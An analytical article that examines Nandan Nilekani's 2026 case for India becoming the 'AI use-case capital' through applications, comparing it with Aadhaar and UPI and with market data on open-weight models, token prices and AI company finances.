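# Nandan Nilekani's case that India can lead in AI through applications

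## What Nilekani said at the India Policy Forum

Nandan Nilekani is an Indian technology entrepreneur who co-founded the software-services company Infosys and later led the creation of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number. On 6 August 2026, at a conference in New Delhi, he argued that India can lead the next phase of artificial intelligence (AI) by building applications that very large numbers of people use, without having to compete on chips and models. He also predicted that large companies will shed staff and that new jobs will come from millions of small businesses. Both ideas predated the conference. Since at least May 2024 he had been calling India the future "use-case capital" of AI, meaning the country that leads in putting AI to practical use.

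The India Policy Forum is a yearly meeting of economists and officials run by the National Council of Applied Economic Research (NCAER). The World Bank and NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, co-hosted it in 2026. The published agenda, NCAER's *India Policy Forum 2026* (2026), lists Nilekani for a twenty-minute opening keynote. NCAER does not appear to have released a recording or a transcript, so his words come from journalists. The fullest accounts are two news agency reports, IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026), published the same day, and PTI's, which Rediff carried as *Nandan Nilekani: Why Small Businesses Will Drive India's Job Growth* (2026), along with Mukherjee's *India Will Become A Leader In Applied AI* (2026). The three accounts agree, but much of their content is paraphrase.

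Nilekani chairs the governing board of NCAER, which hosts the forum, and he had chaired two lectures at the previous year's forum, according to NCAER's *India Policy Forum 2025* (2026). NCAER is also preparing its own research programme on AI and public digital systems, which it announced in a workshop report (NCAER, 2026).

His other positions bear more directly on the argument. Infosys, where he is non-executive chairman, earns its money by fitting technology into the work of other companies. If AI models become cheap and interchangeable and the hard part is making them useful, Infosys sells the hard part. At the company's annual meeting in June 2026 he said the market for AI services could reach $300–400 billion by 2030, according to a profile published with *AI, India & the Speed of Light* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2026. He also backs the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit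 whose people+ai group promotes the kind of application he recommends. He and EkStep's chief executive, Shankar Maruwada, sit on the three-member expert council behind NITI Aayog's *DPI 2047 for Viksit Bharat* (2026), a government roadmap for public digital systems, and the government had recently put him in charge of a task force on reforming examinations. These ties are a reason to check his claims against evidence he did not supply, but a poor reason to dismiss him, since he holds several of the posts because he has already built a system for more than a billion people.

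### The layers of AI

Nilekani's argument depends on seeing AI as a stack of layers, each supplied by different companies. Chips form the bottom layer. According to Tech Policy Press, the advanced ones come from a very short chain of firms: Nvidia sells them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML supplies TSMC's machines. The next layer is data centres, buildings full of these chips, whose computing time Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out as cloud services. Foundation models, which run on those computers, are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The most common kind is the large language model (LLM), and the most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as a farm helpline or a reading tutor. Nilekani cares about this layer because a company can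 build an application on a model that someone else owns. That dependence worries his critics at Tech Policy Press, who doubt that leading in uses is worth much while American companies control the layers below.

AI costs money both to train and to run. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. This takes thousands of chips, and the cost can reach billions of dollars for the most advanced models. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Each answer costs very little, but whoever operates the application pays for every one. A farm helpline that answered ten million questions a day at one rupee each would spend 3.65 billion rupees a year, even if it had trained nothing. A country that leaves training to others must still pay for inference, and Nilekani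 has treated the price of a single use as a test of any Indian application. He said in May 2024 that there was no other way to do it than at "Re 1 per transaction" (BQ Prime, *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World*).

Nilekani refers throughout the speech to digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data, such as Aadhaar and the instant-payment system UPI. Public bodies and companies build services on these systems.

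### The argument in six steps

1. Infrastructure becomes a commodity. The Western focus, Nilekani told the forum, is on "larger models, more chips, more data centres", but "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised". Rival products become interchangeable, in other words, and their sellers compete mainly on price.

2. Value moves to the application layer. When anyone can buy a good model cheaply, the gains lie in what people do with it. Hence the line that most newspapers picked up, that India "can become the AI use-case capital of the world".

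3. India has done this kind of thing before. Building DPI taught Indian institutions how to bring a technology to an entire population, and Nilekani wants them to apply AI "at population scale -- just like we did with DPI", in the words that Mukherjee quotes.

4. The biggest opening is in Indian languages and in voice. Someone who cannot type a question in English, or cannot type at all, may still be able to ask it aloud in Marathi or Tamil.

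5. Farming, health and education come first. AI should solve practical problems that citizens face. Free Press Journal's *India Can Become Global AI Use-Case Capital, Not Just Chip Hub* (2026) gives his aims as higher farm productivity, stronger health services and better results in education.

6. Large companies lose jobs and small ones create them. Large firms will "probably be net job losers in the coming years", Nilekani said, because in a well-structured company "every job is reduced to a few set of tasks", and such tasks are easy to automate.

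The argument depends heavily on its first step, but reports of the August speech contain almost no reasoning for it. Nilekani had given the reasoning five months earlier, at a dinner during the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign-policy conference in Delhi. He said there that two countries were pouring money into the same technology, and he counted five American companies building frontier models and at least five Chinese ones. Know-how also spreads, because a developer can put questions to a rival's model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation that Nilekani thought nobody could stop. He therefore didn't expect AI to end up with only two suppliers, as phone operating systems had. He expected the lead to keep moving from one company to another, and thought a customer unhappy with one supplier, or one country, could switch to another. He said people do not ask who provides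 their electricity, and AI would go the same way. The rival view is that the first company to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can, will take the whole market. Nilekani bluntly dismissed this as a story for raising capital.

This is a respectable argument about models, but it is weaker for the rest of what he called infrastructure in August. One of his two examples of technology markets that came to be controlled by a few companies was cloud computing, with three Western providers, and those providers rent out data centres. He had at least one piece of evidence for chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek's plan to run its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, but he offered none for data centres.

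The argument has a second gap, between its first two steps and the third. If models do become cheap and interchangeable, they become cheap for everybody, including application builders in California and Shenzhen, so falling prices alone give India no lead. The case for India in particular has to come from what its institutions learned while building DPI and from languages that foreign companies may serve badly (steps three and four). As a measure of what had been learned, Nilekani said at the Raisina dinner that his collaborators had needed nine months to build an advice service for farmers in the state of Maharashtra, three months to build one in Ethiopia on the same approach, and three weeks for Amul, a dairy cooperative with 2.6 million farmers. These are his own figures, and they measure how fast a team can launch a service, not whether it makes farmers better off.

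The sixth step is separate from the other five because it doesn't depend on whether a country builds AI or leads in applications. It depends on how firms divide up work. A large company splits its operations into narrow, well-documented roles, which software can take over. In a small firm, the same person may sell, keep the accounts and chase suppliers, and a program that does one of those things leaves the person with the others. Nilekani argued that such workers are harder to replace, and that the country should therefore want more small firms.

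He therefore asked for lighter regulation, easier credit and wider use of the Open Network for Digital Commerce, a public system through which small sellers can reach buyers on many apps. He also called for portable benefits, meaning pensions, insurance and healthcare that stay with workers as they move between employers, gig work and their own businesses. A company's sole worker has no employer to provide these benefits, so the jobs he predicts would be poor ones without some such reform. On 10 September he told the Global Fintech Fest that small businesses could help "AI-proof an economy", according to Prokerala's *India should create millions of small businesses to "AI‑proof" jobs* (2026). He has been less willing to apply the other half of his prediction to his own industry. In October he dismissed fears of job losses at India's IT companies as "hogwash", according to Rediff's *Nandan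 Nilekani: AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Destroy Them* (2026).

### Quotations and headlines

Some claims that circulated after the speech are stronger than anything reporters quoted. The clearest example is the headline of Business Today's *Nandan Nilekani says India's AI edge isn't chips* (2026), which also includes the words "opportunity that could create millions of jobs". In the sentence that IANS quotes, Nilekani contrasted a single firm with a million staff with "a million companies employing one person each". Both come to one million jobs, and the sentence describes how employment might be spread out without forecasting how much there will be. He did forecast more than a million startups by 2035, but that figure counts companies rather than jobs.

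The verb in the IANS headline, "poised to lead", is also the agency's. Nilekani's own was "can become".

Press reports leave it unclear whether Nilekani told India to stay out of chips and models altogether. IANS opens its report by saying that India would lead through applications "rather than competing" in the race for them, which suggests staying out. Later in the same report, he objects to a focus "solely" on frontier models, which is a milder position. The summary of Vikash Laransh's *Small companies will become a major source of employment in the AI era* (2026), in the Hindi edition of Business Standard, supports the milder reading, describing India as concentrating on practical use instead of *only* building chips, data centres and LLMs. These are all paraphrases, and without a transcript nobody can tell which is closest to what he said, but the milder reading fits better with what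 he has said elsewhere.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The earliest part of Nilekani's case is a forecast from December 2023, when he and Tanuj Bhojwani wrote in a magazine article for the IMF (2023) that before the end of the decade more Indians would use AI every day than people in any other country. On 7 May 2024, according to Northeast Herald's *India aims to be the AI use-case capital of the world*, he told a people+ai event in Bengaluru that India was "not in the arms race to build the next LLM". Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani* also includes that quotation. His three fields were already farming, education and healthcare. People+ai was also addressing infrastructure, and that same week it announced a consortium of 24 companies and organisations to set up a network of small, interoperable data centres across India.

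In October 2024, Nilekani spoke at a summit held by Meta, which lets others download and use its Llama models. He advised letting the "big boys" of technology "spend $50 billion each" while India used the results, Business Standard reported. According to TelecomTalk, he said India would use the big models to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples) and then quickly train its own small language models on suitable material.

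Nilekani used the $50 billion figure again in December, in reply to Manish Gupta, the director of Google Research India. Gupta had objected that Nilekani was not preaching what he had practised, because Aadhaar began with foundations and not with use cases. Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024) quotes Nilekani's reply that foundation models were "not the best use of your money" and that a country with that sum should spend it on "compute, infrastructure, and AI cloud".

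This is surprising given the August 2026 speech, in which Nilekani listed chips and data centres among the things the West was focusing on too much. In December 2024 he had treated computing infrastructure as the thing to buy, calling it the raw material and the engine of the game. The two positions can be reconciled, because India might need plenty of computing capacity even if owning it confers no special advantage, just as countries build power stations even though electricity is a commodity. But he does not seem to have explained the change of emphasis, which matters to anyone who wants to base a budget on the speech.

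Nilekani's objection to India building its own models has always been about price rather than principle. Asked on another occasion whether India must invest in them, he said he would not spend a billion dollars on an LLM, but if he could deliver one for $50 million, "sure", TelecomTalk reported.

Nilekani gave the languages argument, step four, its present form in a talk on India in 2035 called "The Great Unlock". He said that to reach a billion people, AI would have to move from Hindi and English to every major Indian language, and from keyboard and touch to voice and video. Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI* quotes his conclusion that this would make India the "AI use capital of the world". AI was one part of a wider programme, which Founding Fuel lists as technology, capital, entrepreneurship and formalisation. The talk also included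 his forecast of one million startups by 2035 at 20% growth a year, according to notes on his slides published as *The Great Unlock*. He gave NCAER the same numbers.

By February 2026 the word Nilekani used most was "diffusion", the spread of a technology through a population and its institutions. In a newspaper article that month, *Turning capability into impact* (2026), he asked how India could do for AI adoption what UPI had done for payments. Three days later, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he called diffusion "both an art and a science", a matter of institutions, policy, trust and bargaining with incumbents (ANI, *Nandan Nilekani: India Can Lead World in AI Use Cases and Diffusion*, 2026). He could also point to "100 by 2030", a newly launched initiative that aims to open up routes for spreading AI in farming, healthcare and education.

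At the summit, Nilekani spoke with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. Business Today's *Nilekani Reveals AI Diffusion Plan For India's Farmers & Economy* (2026) reports Amodei's suggestion that AI could help India's economy to grow by 20–25%. Nilekani does not accept figures like that. Asked about growth at the Raisina dinner in March, he said he was not "in that game". He explained that a person who writes code faster with an AI tool is more productive, but some of the gain is lost when that person works in a group, more in a company, and still more in a whole society. He said people who extrapolate from the individual to the economy were talking "rubbish". He is optimistic that AI will be useful, but he expects that to happen slowly.

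From 2024 to 2026, Nilekani kept the slogan, the three fields, the insistence on low cost and the refusal to race for frontier models. His prediction that AI itself will become a commodity is newer. In 2024 he was content to let richer companies pay for the models. The March 2026 talk was the first in which he argued at length that none of them could keep control of the market. His position on jobs changed the most. In the TelecomTalk interview he said that AI would automate certain tasks but that "very few jobs will be entirely eliminated". At NCAER he expected the same automation to leave India's large companies with fewer workers.

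## Aadhaar and UPI as the model for reaching a billion people

Nilekani's main evidence that India can bring AI to everyone is that it has already done this with an identity number, Aadhaar, and a payment system, UPI. Aadhaar covers nearly every adult, and UPI carries most of the country's non-cash payments. How much of this experience applies to AI depends on how the two systems work and why they spread.

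### An identity check and a payment

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body that Nilekani chaired from 2009 to 2014, runs Aadhaar. When a person enrols, an operator records ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph, along with a name, address, date of birth and sex. Before issuing a twelve-digit number, UIDAI compares the new fingerprints and irises with those already in its database so that nobody gets two.

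Later checks are simpler. A woman opening a bank account gives her number and presses a finger on a scanner. The device encrypts the print, and the bank sends it to UIDAI through a licensed intermediary. UIDAI compares it with the single record under that number and answers yes or no. If she consents, it also sends the bank her name and address, which saves a lot of paperwork. Aadhaar does nothing more than this, and banks, phone companies and welfare offices supply the services. Suresh Goyal, NCAER's director general, told an NCAER workshop in June 2026 that Aadhaar's builders first presented it as a platform and not as a card.

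UPI moves money between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company owned by banks, has operated it since 2016 under the supervision of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). A customer who buys vegetables for 80 rupees sets off this sequence:

1. She opens a UPI app, scans the QR code on the stall, and enters the amount and her PIN. The code contains the seller's payment address, which stands in for his account number.
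2. The app passes her request to its partner bank, which forwards it to NPCI.
3. NPCI finds the seller's bank and asks the customer's bank for the money.
4. The customer's bank checks her PIN and balance and deducts 80 rupees.
5. NPCI tells the seller's bank to credit him, and both sides get a confirmation.

A UPI payment takes a few seconds, and the banks settle with each other afterwards through the RBI. The app never holds the money, so buyer and seller can use different apps and different banks.

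Aadhaar has more than 1.3 billion living holders, according to UIDAI, and Nilekani wrote in February 2026 that the system had authenticated identities over 164 billion times. UPI processed 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, or about 824 million payments a day, according to NPCI data in Prokerala's *Festive cheer* (2026). Monthly volume has grown about sixfold in five years, from 4.18 billion payments in November 2021 (The Statesman, *UPI posts marginal dip of 1% with 20.47 bn transactions*).

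Most of these payments are small. UPI accounted for only 9.6% of the value of payments in the first half of 2026, according to RBI figures in Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). The average UPI payment was 1,297 rupees, down from 1,848 in 2021, which suggests that people increasingly use UPI for everyday shopping.

### Why they spread

Both systems have open interfaces, meaning published rules that let one organisation's software use another's. A small bank could offer instant payments over the existing network instead of building its own. Nilekani says of this approach, "We gave them the road." ONDC, the public commerce network, and Account Aggregator, a system for sharing financial records with the owner's consent, follow the same pattern.

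NPCI also let private companies compete for UPI's users. These companies spent heavily on cashback offers and on putting QR codes in shops, work that a government department would probably have done slowly. NPCI's own app, BHIM, has remained far behind the private ones.

Price mattered too. A shop that accepts a card pays a percentage of each sale, called the merchant discount rate. UPI merchants paid up to 0.30% until the government abolished the charge in January 2020. Since then, a street vendor has been able to accept UPI for the cost of a printed code.

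Finally, adoption depended on the state, which made Aadhaar a condition of many welfare benefits and of filing income tax. In November 2016, a few months after UPI's launch, the government cancelled most of the country's banknotes by value, just as a price war was making mobile data cheap. Nilekani's account of shared building blocks is accurate, but it leaves out the compulsion and the luck, and an AI tutor or farm helpline would have to spread without either.

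A parliamentary committee put the industry's yearly cost of running free UPI payments at 207 billion rupees, against a government subsidy of 20 billion, according to Prokerala's *UPI sustainability* (2026). Banks and payment companies cover most of the difference. The committee warned that this could hold back spending on security and on expansion into smaller towns (Mondal, *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee*, 2026).

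In September 2026 the government therefore announced a 0.4% fee, capped at 300 rupees, on UPI payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees, according to Mondal's *Centre sets 0.4% fee on UPI merchant payments above Rs 2,000* (2026). Customers and the smallest vendors would still pay nothing. About three-quarters of merchants have never taken a payment that large, NPCI's chief executive said in IANS's *New UPI MDR policy will not affect three-fourths of merchants* (2026). The opposition called the fee a tax. Two days before it was due to start, NPCI postponed it until after Diwali, according to The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred No new date announced* (2026). There was still no new date on 1 December, when Punjabi Jagran predicted an announcement soon in *UPI ਲੈਣ-ਦੇਣ 'ਚ ਨਵੰਬਰ ਦੌਰਾਨ 21% ਦਾ ਉਛਾਲ* (2026). UPI payments have been free for nearly seven years, and the system still has no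 settled source of funding.

### Effects on borrowers and on food rations

People can use a system heavily without being much better off, so transaction counts alone don't measure its benefits. For UPI, some of the best evidence of benefits concerns credit. *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access* (2024), by the economists Shashwat Alok, Pulak Ghosh, Nirupama Kulkarni and Manju Puri, uses consumer loan records to compare areas with high and low UPI adoption. In the high-adoption areas, lending rose by about 4% to people with no credit history and by about 8% to people with poor credit scores, while default rates did not rise. Lending probably grew because a street vendor can show a lender a UPI history, whereas cash sales leave no record.

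Areas did not adopt UPI at random, so some of the difference could reflect other changes in those places. More lending is also not necessarily good. A speaker at the NCAER workshop asked whether borrowers were using such credit for investment, for consumption or out of distress, and the loan records don't show which.

The evidence on Aadhaar comes from a stronger study design and is less favourable. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, reports a randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand, covering 132 sub-districts with about 15 million recipients of subsidised food. In some sub-districts, recipients had to pass an Aadhaar fingerprint check at the ration shop before collecting their grain. The others kept the old procedure at first. Because the sub-districts were assigned by chance, differences in outcome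 between the two groups can be attributed to the check.

The fingerprint check alone did not reduce theft. Shopkeepers mostly stole by handing over less grain than they recorded, and a fingerprint proves only that the customer came to the shop. Collecting rations became slightly more costly for the average household. Most of the people wrongly excluded were from the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began. The value of the food these households received fell by about 10%.

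The state later began using the electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and cut deliveries accordingly. Theft then fell a lot, but so did the amount of grain legitimate recipients got.

The same three economists had earlier studied biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh, in a randomised trial covering about 19 million people, and found nearly the opposite. *Building State Capacity* (2016) reports that wages from a public-works programme arrived faster and with less theft, and that the cards did not shut people out. The two trials are not a clean comparison, because those cards were not Aadhaar and the programme was different. Andhra Pradesh also differed in continuing to pay people who had no card, which probably mattered a great deal. A biometric check can help or harm the same kind of household depending on what officials do when it fails.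 This supports Nilekani's view that institutions matter more than the technology, but it also means that 164 billion authentications do not prove the institutions are good.

### Who owns the apps

UPI is India's closest test of what happens when the country builds shared infrastructure and leaves applications to the market. Two apps came to dominate. PhonePe handled 45.6% of payments in November 2025, according to *UPI Records 20.47 Billion Transactions in November 2025* (Gupta, 2025), and Google Pay handled roughly another third. Google owns Google Pay, and the American retailer Walmart gained control of PhonePe in 2018 when it bought the app's parent company, the Indian shopping site Flipkart. NPCI announced in 2020 that no app should have more than 30% of UPI volume, but it repeatedly postponed the limit, and at the end of 2024 it moved the deadline to December 2026.

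The leading apps have earned little from payments. They have no merchant fee to share, so they rely on selling other things, such as phone recharges, insurance, loans and the speakers that announce payments in shops. PhonePe had revenue of about 71 billion rupees in the year to March 2025 and still lost about 17 billion. Free payments may have helped to concentrate the market, since a company that earns nothing on each transaction needs a rich parent company to fund its growth.

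The postponed fee would change this somewhat. Apps would receive a fifth of the 150–180 billion rupees it could bring in, according to Business Standard's *Higher-than-expected 40 bps UPI fee set to boost fintech earnings* (2026). That would be 30–36 billion rupees, and PhonePe and Google Pay would collect most of it if they kept their present share.

Gaurav Gogoi, an opposition member of parliament, said the policy would "help major American corporations", according to Prokerala's *Congress MPs say Parliament Standing Committee didn't discuss MDR charges* (2026). He has a point about the apps, but four-fifths of the fee would go to banks and payment processors. The finance ministry had already dismissed reports of outside influence as false, according to ANI's *Govt Opens Door to Nominal MDR on Select UPI Merchant Payments* (2026).

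Whether UPI counts as a success depends on what a country hopes to gain from applications. If the aim is cheap and useful services for ordinary people, UPI is a success whoever owns PhonePe, because shopkeepers and customers kept most of the benefit, but it is a warning for a country that wants profitable Indian companies. "Use-case capital" covers both aims, and Nilekani does not choose between them in his speech.

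There is a further difficulty, which I think is the most serious one for the comparison.

In payments, India controls the underlying layer and foreign companies own the popular apps. NPCI can therefore set the terms. The new rules forbid the apps to add platform fees and fix each party's share of the merchant fee. Nilekani's plan for AI reverses this arrangement, with Indian applications running on models that foreigners may own. An Indian regulator can set what Google Pay charges for a UPI payment, but it has much less control over what an American laboratory charges for its model.

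### From payments to AI answers

A payment has one correct result, and the records at two banks will show whether 80 rupees left one account and reached the other. No such record exists for checking an AI answer about a sick crop. The answer can sound fluent and confident but be wrong, and the farmer may not find out for weeks, if ever. NPCI was able to make thousands of institutions reliable by requiring them all to follow one message format, but a shared format would not ensure that AI advice is correct.

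Aadhaar is closer to AI in this respect, because a fingerprint match is a statistical judgement that sometimes fails. But the task is still narrow, and the result is either yes or no. The Jharkhand trial shows how much trouble even such a limited system can cause when a household's food depends on it.

The committee's estimate of UPI's cost, 207 billion rupees, comes to roughly 80 paise for each payment UPI is on course to handle in 2026, not far below Nilekani's target of one rupee for an AI transaction. But much of UPI's cost goes on shared systems, so one more payment adds very little, whereas every AI answer uses more computing time. A payment also moves money, from which a provider can take a small fee. A farmer who asks when to sow has made no sale, so somebody else has to pay for the answer, and India has struggled to find someone to cover the cost even of UPI.

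Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at India's statistics ministry, told the NCAER workshop that government systems can increasingly exchange data, but that AI also needs shared definitions to interpret the data correctly. If two departments define a household differently, software can transfer records between them without error and still draw the wrong conclusion. DPI connected the systems, but much of the work on shared definitions remains.

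Nilekani replies that the comparison is about getting a technology to a billion people, not about the technology itself. At the February summit, ANI reported, he called this "a different ball game" from building the technology. On this view, India learned from UPI how to get rival banks, start-ups and officials to accept common rules, a skill that should be useful whatever the product is. Ravi Bapna, a business professor at the University of Minnesota, made a similar point at the NCAER workshop, saying that a technology's benefits depend on investment in institutions, skills and leadership.

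People had to persuade banks to join UPI, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks a better AI model will spread by itself. It is a weaker answer to the problem of wrong advice, since those people did not have to judge whether each payment was wise. Some of their persuasive power also came from the RBI, which regulates every bank in the country, whereas schools, clinics and farm offices answer to many different authorities, mostly in the states.

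### Samdub's criticism

Mila Samdub, a researcher on India's digital infrastructure and a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, rejects both the model and the analogy. Samdub (2025), in *India as the 'AI Use Case Capital of the World'*, calls the slogan hype that presents poverty as a business opportunity. He argues that Aadhaar's promoters used the promise of financial inclusion to justify giving software and finance companies access to hundreds of millions of new customers, and that talk of AI use cases serves the same purpose. In his view, problems in farming, health and education need structural reform, and chatbots distract from it.

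The credit study is consistent with both Samdub's account and Nilekani's. Lending to people whom banks had ignored can be read as inclusion or as the creation of a market, and stable default rates suggest only that the borrowers could repay. Samdub also writes that reliance on systems such as Aadhaar may have harmed the poor more than it helped them. The Jharkhand results support the part about harm, but they come from one programme in one state, and the trial in Andhra Pradesh suggests the opposite.

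His evidence about the market is harder to dismiss. He cites a 2024 survey of more than 120 Indian generative AI start-ups, in which 70% sold only to businesses and farming was not among the five leading sectors. He also quotes a venture capital report that called the poorest billion Indians "unmonetizable". If that is right, private companies will not build most of the applications Nilekani wants. Nilekani can answer that he never relied on venture capital for them, since governments, cooperatives and charities pay for the farm services he cites. But he would then be conceding that AI for the poor may lack the competition between private apps that spread UPI.

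Samdub's best example is Jugalbandi, a chatbot that Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras launched in 2023 to explain government services in Indian languages. It attracted a lot of publicity, but two years later he could find no usage figures, and its website had stopped working. NPCI, by contrast, publishes UPI's volumes every month, so anyone can see whether people still use it.

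## Whether value moves from chips and models to applications

India has little say over what foreign laboratories charge, so Nilekani's plan relies on competition to make models cheap. IANS reported him as saying this will happen "eventually". The forecast is hard to refute because it has no date, but the market at the end of 2026 gives some idea of how far it has come true.

For the premise to hold, several companies would have to sell models of nearly equal quality, and customers would have to be able to switch between them easily, so that competition pushes prices down. Application makers would also have to keep part of the saving as profit, which cheap models alone do not guarantee. If their rivals buy the same cheap model, they may have to pass the whole saving on to customers.

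### How close the models are

The developer of a closed model sells access to it and keeps its trained parameters, or weights, private. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. If the licence allows, any company with enough chips can therefore sell access to the model for little more than the cost of running it. The better open-weight models are, the smaller the premium the developer of a closed model can charge.

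Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. The measure counts back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

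Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months and reports that closed models held the top four places in the ranking on 1 September, followed by four open models.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, knowingly or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Estimates also differ for a single model. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, whereas the research firm SemiAnalysis says it caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had started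 selling sixteen months earlier.

The gap also keeps reopening. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). That put it three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis revises the index's tests periodically, which may explain part of the change, but Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 in the meantime. Raschka's figures also show no steady narrowing since 2024.

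Nilekani's claim about the number of suppliers is better supported. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI among those that Kimi overtook. Adding Moonshot itself, Anthropic, Google and Amazon makes eight serious developers in two countries. A customer who can accept a model as good as the best one a few months ago has plenty of suppliers to choose from.

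### Prices and the cost of switching

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Opus 5.5.

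The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output. By February 2026, MiniMax M2.5, a much more capable open-weight model, cost about $0.30 and $1.10, according to the website Brain Drip. M2.5 solved 80.2% of the problems on a well-known software-engineering test, against 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which cost ten to twenty times as much.

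The leading companies feel this pressure, though not yet very strongly. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about 3.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue.

Programmers can switch models easily. Willison tried Kimi on the day it came out by pointing an existing command-line tool at Moonshot's web address, which worked because Moonshot accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI. Large customers are free to leave too. According to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic's customers "can walk at any time". Some may have left already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's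 slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others.

Switching models is harder for a public service than for an individual. *The Wrong Scale*, an essay by a product consultant, responds to Nilekani's talk at the Raisina dinner. The consultant switches between American and Chinese coding tools all the time and thinks this is sensible for one person. But a health or farm service that changed models would have to recheck its answers, because models differ in what they refuse to discuss and in how well they handle Indian languages. It would also have to retrain staff and win back users' trust. The essay is right that Nilekani's argument leaves out these difficulties. An agency can reduce them by keeping its own test questions and running a second model from the start, but it has to pay for both before it needs them.

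### Where the profits were in 2026

Chipmakers should be among the first companies to lose revenue or margin if value moves away from infrastructure, and Nvidia has lost neither. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8%, slightly higher than the year before. After all operating expenses, it kept $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, a margin that sellers of commodities do not earn.

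Nvidia's forecast shows a faint sign of change. The company expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the next quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would be a fall of three points, but the margin would still be far higher than a commodity business would earn.

Anthropic, which develops AI models, is preparing to sell shares to the public. Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had the year before. Yet the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Nolan puts its margin at 15%, down from 19%, excluding share-based pay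 and charges for a donation programme.

Much of the money went to suppliers of computing. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on computing capacity rented at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. This suggests that computing is not a commodity, since buyers do not usually pay extra for quick delivery of a commodity or sign contracts of that size to secure it.

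Open-weight models do not remove this bottleneck. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, but those companies also needed chips. Free models are therefore good business for chip makers, and Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers download them.

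Demand for the newest models also counts against Nilekani's premise. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some of this reflects customers moving to each new version as it replaces the last, but many could have switched to a cheaper open-weight model of similar age to the one they were leaving and did not. At the Raisina dinner, Nilekani said that today's models could create value for ten years even if progress stopped. *The Wrong Scale* objects that usefulness is too low a standard for a national service, since laws, crops and diseases change. Nilekani may still be right that today's models would remain useful, but the customers who spend the most want newer ones.

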